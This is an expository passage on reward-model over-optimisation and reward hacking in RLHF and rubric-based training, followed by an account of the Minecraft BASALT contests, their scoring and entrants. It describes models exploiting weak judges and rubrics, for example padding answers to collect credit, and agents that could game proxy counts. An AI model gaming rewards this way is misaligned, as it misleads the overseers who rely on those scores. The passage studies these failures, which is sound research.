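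If training continues long enough, a model usually finds answers that the learned reward scores too highly. This is called *over-optimisation*. The learned reward keeps rising, while the quality it is supposed to measure levels off and then falls. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. An over-optimised model does get better at earning the reward, but the reward no longer matches what users want.

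Measuring this with people would require new human judgements throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a "gold-standard" reward model play the part of the human judges. It supplied the labels for training other reward models, and it scored the policies that trained on those models. Its score followed a regular curve, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) writes as

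R(d) = d · (a − b log d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, quality rises until d is about 2.7, then falls back to its starting level at about 7.4, beyond which the model is worse than it was before training.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found two separate causes of reward hacking in training on rubrics, one of which is a weak judge. They trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as Gunjal and colleagues had done, and had three stronger models check its decisions. The three unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly counted as met early in training, and 65% by the end. The most common error was to count a two-part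 criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one part. In the bicarbonate example, a judge that gave credit for showing the calculation but ignored the missing lower dose would raise the dangerous answer's score from 0.38 to 0.51.

The other cause is the rubric. With a much better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the training reward and the stronger models' scores stayed close together. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

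About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. A model trained on such rubrics can score higher by adding material, and its answers did become longer and contain more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present this link as a correlation and do not claim to have proven the cause.

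No people took part in the overall comparison. The three models agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but that check covered only individual criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result with other judges. After rubric training on clinical consultations, coverage rose by 5 points and appropriateness fell by 28. When the judges compared answers without the rubric, one preferred the untrained model's answers in about two-thirds of pairs, and another did in nearly all.

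### Remedies for over-optimisation

A stronger judge reduces the loss of quality but doesn't prevent it. In the medical runs, replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger judge cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95. Another option is to stop training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge, based on how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it gives when the rubric is in its prompt. This resemblance peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in scores from the stronger models, while scores from GPT-4o-mini kept rising almost to the end of training.

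More data should also help, since the reward model would make fewer mistakes for the policy to exploit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a law relating quality to the amount of optimisation and the number of comparisons. It fitted their experiments with an R² of 97% to 99%, though a large reward model again replaced human judges.

Methods that skip the reward model, such as DPO, still have the problem. Sun and van der Schaar cite evidence that DPO is more robust, but the 2024 study of scaling laws found that the same curve describes DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

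One remedy is to keep updating the reward during training. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) learned one reward for answers to adults and another for answers to children, using 4,000 example answers split evenly between the two audiences. GPT-5.1 wrote the examples, although the title refers to imitating humans. The discriminator uses only eight named features, including the answer's length, its topics, and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a person can inspect the weights.

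Under those weights, longer answers earned more reward. When Wiliński and colleagues froze the reward and trained a cloned model on it, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, against 532 in the examples. The model's answers eventually earned more reward than the examples from which the reward was learned. Another model, acting as judge, preferred the resulting answers to the original model's in 58.1% of decided comparisons, down from 79.0% after cloning alone. Refitting the discriminator on the model's recent answers instead kept length near 648 tokens and raised the win rate to 85.8%.

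Removing length from the features worked almost as well, reaching 83.7% even with a frozen reward. But unlike refitting, it requires someone to know which feature the model will exploit. The method did less well with a second language model, reaching 61.8%, while simply training on the helpfulness and harmlessness marks reached 75.9%.

Refitting a reward model requires a continuing supply of good examples or human choices. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining it on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

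The equivalent for rubrics is to change the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random subset of the criteria at every training step, so the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts. Neither approach can add a criterion that nobody thought of, such as a penalty for padding, unless something outside the rubric reveals the need for it.

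### Answers that a program can check

Many mathematics and programming tasks avoid this problem because a program can compare the final answer with the known one, or run the code against tests, and return a reward of 1 or 0. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this is a rubric with a single criterion and a program as the judge. Nobody has to infer the reward, and the policy can't exploit the errors of a learned judge, although it can still exploit gaps in the tests.

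Even so, better scores under a checkable reward do not prove that the model learned what the reward describes. Sun and van der Schaar cite studies in which spurious or minimal rewards also improved performance in mathematics, apparently because training taught the models a more effective answer format. The same caution applies to gains under a learned reward.

Many requests can also be checked only in part. Tests can show whether a program works, but not whether it satisfies "write clear code that another person could maintain". For such cases, Wiliński and colleagues describe VARL, which combines the checker's reward with a discriminator trained on example answers, so that a model cannot raise its test score by abandoning everything else the examples have in common.

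## Measuring success without a reward: the Minecraft BASALT contests

Most studies of learning without a reward do have one. The researchers write it, hide it from the learner, and use it to make demonstrations, to score the results, or both:

- Fu and colleagues sampled their house-navigation demonstrations from the best policy under a hidden reward.
- Bahdanau and colleagues programmed a reward for the block relations and measured AGILE's success rate with it.
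- Lin and colleagues assigned eight random preference weights to each flight customer, then checked the model's choices against those weights.
- Hwang and colleagues assigned preferences to the simulated users of the robot arm with the mug, and measured how often the learned reward agreed with them.

When the true reward is known, researchers can measure exactly how well a method recovers it. But they can then test only rewards that somebody could write down. Lin and colleagues' model, for instance, started with the list of eight features. Such studies are good evidence that a method can recover a reward of a known form, but much weaker evidence about tasks where nobody knows what form the reward should take. Bahdanau and colleagues' block shapes were an exception, and they had to judge those results by eye.

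### How a test environment can give the task away

An environment can reveal information about a reward even when the reward is hidden from the agent. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) give the example of Atari games in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*. In many of these games, an agent that doesn't play properly gets stuck or dies, so agents that seek only novelty score well without ever receiving the score.

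The other example is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling over. In adversarial imitation, a discriminator that has learned nothing gives every state–action pair a probability of 1/2, which the usual formula, −log(1 − D), turns into a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, per step. This reward is the same whatever the robot does, but an attempt ends when the robot falls, so the agent earns more by staying upright. It reaches a true score of about 1,000, a third of the expert's. A new imitation method could get that far on Hopper without learning anything from the demonstrations.

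Shah, the lead organiser of the BASALT contests, adds in the Alignment Newsletter that researchers usually tune a method's settings by checking the hidden reward. Nobody can do this on a task without a reward, so published results may be too optimistic. Researchers who have a hidden reward may also be tempted to use demonstrations from an agent trained on it. One study that Shah summarises found that the best settings differ between these demonstrations and human ones. People stop to think, for example, so in the same situation a person sometimes does nothing and sometimes makes the useful move.

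The contests were an attempt to avoid all of this by having no reward. BASALT stands for "Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost Lifelike Tasks". The contests ran in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

### Four tasks in plain English

The tasks take place in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a world made of blocks and build things in it. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, reprint the descriptions that competitors received in 2022. In short:

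- *Find a cave.* The agent starts on a plain and has three minutes to get inside a cave and end the attempt there. It may not dig down to reach one.
- *Make a waterfall.* The agent starts in the mountains with a bucket of water. Within five minutes it has to build a beautiful waterfall, move to a good viewpoint and take a "scenic picture", which it does by ending the attempt.
- *Pen animals.* The agent has five minutes to fence in at least two animals of one kind next to a village house. The pen needs a gate, and the agent must not harm the village, for instance by taking animals from an existing pen.
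- *Build a house.* The agent has twelve minutes to build a house in the style of the village, in an appropriate place, and then give a short tour by turning round slowly.

A program with access to the game's data could count the animals in a pen, but "beautiful" and "appropriate" are harder to program.

Minecraft suits this kind of test because players pursue so many different goals in it. Learning to survive and explore doesn't tell an agent that the organisers want it to build a waterfall. The game is also popular, so experienced players are easy to hire, and YouTube has a huge supply of videos for pretraining.

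Competitors could use any method, including a hand-written reward or a script. The main restriction was that they could not extract extra information from the simulator. An agent had to work from the image on its screen and a few other details, such as its inventory, much as a kitchen robot has to rely on its cameras.

The contests provide little evidence about language-conditioned rewards, though, because each team submitted a separate agent for each task, so the engineers and judges read the descriptions and the agents did not have to. In the online discussion *BASALT*, one commenter objected that the contest would be more interesting if designers did not know the tasks in advance. Someone writing as an organiser replied that designers of real systems do know their task. The same person predicted that hand-written heuristics would not be enough unless designers spent so much effort on them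 that learning from demonstrations would have been quicker, but the commenter could imagine solving the waterfall task without machine learning.

### From judges' choices to scores

The organisers scored the agents in four steps:

1. Run every agent in the same test worlds and record videos.
2. Show two videos to a judge who has read the task description, and ask which agent did the task better. The judge can also call a draw.
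3. Feed the answers into TrueSkill, a rating system for games. It keeps an estimate of each agent's skill and of how uncertain that estimate is, and each new result changes an uncertain rating more than a settled one. As in the models that turn people's choices between two summaries into rewards, the agent with the higher rating is more likely to win.
4. For each task, convert the rating x to (x − μ) / max(σ, 1), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings on that task. Then average over the four tasks.

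The lower limit of 1 in step 4 matters when all the agents are about equally bad. If σ is 0.2, dividing by it would turn a gap of 0.1 between two agents into a gap of 0.5. With the limit, the gap stays at 0.1.

These scores are relative, so an agent that scores 0.7 is well above the average entrant but may still fail most of the time, and scores from different years are not comparable. Shah and colleagues also concede in their proposal that judges may put weight on the wrong things and that their reasons can be hard to see. The organisers accepted this because they saw no alternative. Shah argues that any automatic test of success could be turned into a reward function, and the tasks were meant not to have one.

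Human judgement is also slow and costs money, which affected the competitors as much as the organisers. The proposal put the price at about $100 per submission. Without a score, the teams had trouble telling whether a change to their agent had helped. The 2021 contest had a public leaderboard where volunteers compared videos, but it collected too few comparisons, and the final ranking was completely different from the leaderboard's.

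### The 2021 contest

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, give the scores:

| Team | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS (state machine, cloned navigation) | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 |
| Obsidian (IQ-Learn) | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
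| NotYourRL (imitation) | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Organisers' behaviour-cloning baseline | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 |

The baseline's results on the waterfall task show why these tasks are hard to learn by cloning demonstrations. It learned to walk to waterfalls but usually did not make one. In a later collection of demonstrations, the average waterfall video lasts 84 seconds, or about 1,700 frames, and pouring the water takes up very few of them, so a policy that never pours is right almost all of the time.

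The KAIROS team tried cloning and adversarial imitation and gave up on both. They had only 40 to 80 demonstrations per task and four days of computing for all four tasks. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, describe what they built instead:

- *A classifier.* People labelled 81,888 frames with any of 12 situations, such as "inside a cave" or "animals in view", or with "none". A network learned to recognise these situations in pictures of 64 by 64 pixels.
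- *A navigation policy.* Another network cloned the demonstrators' movements, leaving out everything else they did.
- *A position estimate.* The agent could not look up its location, so the program added up its own movements, at 0.216 metres for each frame of walking. When the agent got stuck behind an obstacle, the estimate went wrong.
- *A state machine.* Hand-written rules used the classifier and the position estimate to choose the next step, which was either the navigation policy or a script. After building a pen, for example, the agent went back to where it had last seen animals and lured them in with food.

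In effect, the team wrote their own interpretation of the instructions into the labels. The label for a good view of the waterfall meant only that water was in view, so it did not capture "beautiful". The judges still preferred this agent's waterfalls by a wide margin, probably because most competing agents made none.

KAIROS won only because of that margin. On the other three tasks, its average score was −0.05, compared with 0.74 for Obsidian and 0.69 for NotYourRL. The order of the top three may also be due to chance. Milani and colleagues report that judges called 80% of the 2021 matches a draw. An agent's rating was typically uncertain by about 0.7 per task, or about 0.35 for a four-task average if the errors are independent, and first and third place were only 0.12 apart. Shah and colleagues say that a second round of judging might well have ranked the three differently, though all of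 them were far ahead of everyone else.

### How IQ-Learn works

Obsidian used a form of IRL called inverse Q-learning. *IQ-Learn* (2021) avoids the inner training loop of older IRL methods by learning a single function, Q(s, a). This is the total reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, including a bonus for keeping its choices varied, as in maximum-entropy IRL. The value of a state, the policy and the reward all follow from Q:

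V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions a

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (average of V over the possible next states)

Suppose an agent can walk towards a dark opening in a hillside, with Q = 2, or away from it, with Q = 1. The value of its state is log(e² + e¹) = 2.31, so it walks towards the opening with probability e^(2 − 2.31) = 0.73. If the next state has a value of 1.5 and γ is 0.99, the reward for that step is 2 − 0.99 × 1.5, or about 0.5.

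The paper proves that, for a fixed policy, rewards and Q-functions correspond one-to-one, so the search can run over Q without leaving out any reward. Training raises the reward along the demonstrations and lowers the value of the starting states, which replaces log Z in the maximum-entropy likelihood. The policy is a formula in Q, so it doesn't need retraining after each change to the reward.

Obsidian's agents learned from the organisers' demonstrations and their own practice, with no extra labels. The team used the same method for all four tasks, changing only a few settings. They gave the policy a recurrent network so that it could remember earlier frames, which made a large difference on the waterfall task. Agents with this memory learned to stay close after placing the water and end the attempt there, instead of wandering off. The team still did some engineering, deleting idle moments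 from the demonstrations and preventing the agent from ending an attempt unless it was confident enough.

This is the best result for IRL in either contest. With far less human work on each task, it did about as well overall as a system with 82,000 labels and a set of scripts, and better on caves and pens. But the judges saw only the policy's behaviour. Nobody tested whether the reward contained in Q described the task well, or whether another agent could have learned from it.

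### An accurate reward model that did not help

NotYourRL wanted to learn a reward from people's preferences between short clips. The team ran out of time to collect any, so they generated the preferences with three rules:

- A clip from a human demonstration beats a clip from the agent.
- A clip from the agent beats a clip from a policy that acts at random.
- A clip from late in an attempt beats a clip from earlier in it.

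The resulting reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. However, training an agent on this reward did not visibly improve its behaviour, and the team submitted an agent that had learned by imitation alone.

The team suspected that the clips were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. The rules support this, since none of them mentions a cave or a waterfall. A network can satisfy the first two by recognising how a person moves the camera. LangGoalIRL's discriminator had the same fault when it learned to recognise machine-written instructions. The accuracy figure measured only agreement with the three rules. Because the task had no hidden reward to compare with the learned reward, the team had to watch the agent to discover this.

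### The 2022 contest

For the second contest, OpenAI supplied VPT, a large network pretrained on videos of people playing Minecraft, and the organisers released more than 600 hours of demonstrations. The new baseline was VPT trained further on each task by behavioural cloning. The number of teams rose from 37 to 63, and 65 online workers gave 3,049 usable judgements. The organisers also recorded two expert players and an agent that acted at random.

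| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (scripts and trained detectors) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (copies from similar moments) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (improved cloning) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
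| KAIROS (IQ-Learn and preferences) | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt (reward model from preferences) | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The winner was again partly scripted. The GoUp team noticed that in every task the agent walks around, finds a target and then does something there. They used VPT for the walking, and they trained detectors for caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops on about 26,000 labelled images. Scripts did most of the rest. For the house, the agent followed fixed sequences of actions to build the pillars, walls and doors, and a standard image-processing method kept it facing the right way.

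UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the moment most similar to its own situation and copied what the player did next until the two situations became too different. The voggite team gave rare actions more weight in cloning so that its agent would learn the rare but decisive ones. The baseline also failed to carry out long plans on the waterfall, pen and house tasks. The thesis *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) examines the baseline's attempts and attributes this failure to its short memory.

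KAIROS, which had won in 2021 with scripts, now entered a method much closer to the contest's purpose. The method combined IQ-Learn with a reward model fitted to people's choices between videos of the agent, and trained one Q-function on both. KAIROS finished slightly below the baseline, as did KABasalt, which also worked on learning a reward from preferences. The differences are too small to mean anything, but neither team gained from learning a reward. The organisers' advisers gave both teams research prizes.

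These results are weak evidence that learned rewards cannot work on these tasks. The organisers retrained the finalists' agents with at most four days of computing on one graphics card and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks together. KABasalt spent much of its effort getting reinforcement learning software to work with VPT. The results are better evidence about what a small team can achieve in four months, and scripts won twice on that measure.

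Judges called between 28% and 44% of matches a draw, depending on the task, down from 80% the year before. Better agents may explain part of the drop, but the organisers had also replaced a small pool of contractors with online workers and asked them to justify every choice.

### What the judges noticed

The organisers also asked more specific questions about each pair of videos. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) includes the answers, along with nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the tasks. GoUp's agent created waterfalls about as often as the human players but did much worse on its choice of location and the quality of the picture, which a success rate alone would not have shown. On the cave task, the agent could reach places likely to have caves but often failed to find one, which suggests a problem with its cave detector.

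No learning agent beat the humans on any question. Milani and colleagues suggest including the random agent as a check on the judges, since it should do badly on everything except harm to the village. An agent that does nothing useful also does very little damage, so avoiding harm to the village cannot be the only measure of success.

They also looked for measures that were easier to collect, such as counting movement keys to estimate distance or right-clicks to estimate how many blocks a player places. Building a house takes about 180 right-clicks. These counts can show that an agent is standing still, but Milani and colleagues warn against training on them, because an agent could click 180 times without building anything.

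### Scripts and learned rewards

The organiser's prediction about heuristics was half right, since scripts were enough to win but not to match people. Their success is consistent with rewards being hard to write, because both winning teams wrote parts of the policy directly instead of writing a reward. Someone who knows how to build a house in Minecraft can list the actions without defining what makes a house good.

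The scripts were strongest on tasks that require a short, exact sequence of actions, such as pouring water or placing blocks. Demonstrations contain few examples of each sequence, and a small mistake ruins the sequence. Learned policies did comparatively well on the cave task, which mostly requires walking and looking.

Very little of this approach carries over to a new task. A fifth task would have needed new labels and scripts, while Obsidian could have run the same method on new demonstrations. Four tasks known in advance, with months to prepare, are about the best case for hand engineering. The comparison would probably look different for a household robot that gets a new request every day, but no contest has tested that.

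### Where the tasks stand in 2026

The strongest recent results come from imitation rather than learned rewards. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Mirror, which divides the problem between two networks. The first is a video generator, trained on about 2,900 hours of Minecraft play and then on the demonstrations for each task. It takes what the agent has seen so far and produces a short video of what a good player would do next. The second learns which keys and mouse movements cause a given change on the screen.

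The second network starts without having learned what the controls do. It tries to follow the generated video, usually fails, and learns from what its actions did instead. Because the generator makes a new plan from wherever the agent ends up, a mistake does not spoil the rest of the attempt. If the plan shows the agent mining a block and the agent hasn't learned how, the generator keeps producing that plan until random variation in the agent's actions produces the right action. After five hours of play, Mirror outperformed the earlier learned methods on caves and waterfalls, without a reward or a record of the demonstrators' keystrokes.

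| Method (success rate, %, in 11 worlds per task) | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 82 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Mirror, also trained on players' recorded actions | 91 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| UniTeam | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KAIROS, 2022 entry | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloned VPT | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VIPER | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GoUp | 36 | 36 | 18 | 91 |
| People | 95 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

Every learned method still fails completely at building the pen and the house. Four vision-language-action models built for Minecraft found caves in 36% to 45% of worlds but failed every other task. The two entries that rely on a learned reward did no better than behavioural cloning. KAIROS's entry matched cloning exactly, and VIPER, which rewards an agent for behaviour to which a video model assigns a high probability, scored zero on every task.

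Each world counts for 9 percentage points here, so Mirror and UniTeam differ by only two worlds on caves. Mirror also used far more computing. Pretraining its video generator took about 4,700 hours on modern graphics processors, while the contest allowed 96 hours on one much older card. The table shows what is now possible on these tasks, but it is not a fair comparison of the methods.

Ryu and colleagues also replaced the judges with fixed rules that count a waterfall as a success if the agent pours the water and has the waterfall in view in the last frame. Success rates are easier to compare across years than TrueSkill scores, but they don't measure quality. Under these rules, GoUp's scripted houses succeeded in 91% of worlds, close to the human rate of 100%, while the judges in 2022 had scored them at 1.11, against 2.28 and 2.34 for the two people. Milani and colleagues' guidelines for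 the benchmark require human judges for final results, and nobody has yet measured the quality of Mirror's waterfalls by that standard.

Automatic judges may be able to fill part of this gap. *MCU* (2023), a Minecraft benchmark whose tasks include building a house and a waterfall, uses a vision-language model to evaluate attempts and reports 91.5% agreement with human ratings. With a judge that good, comparing agents and checking whether a change has helped would take much less human effort. By Shah's argument, the judge could also serve as a reward. Its remaining disagreements with humans would then matter more, because agents would learn to exploit them, as when robots trained on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer more often.
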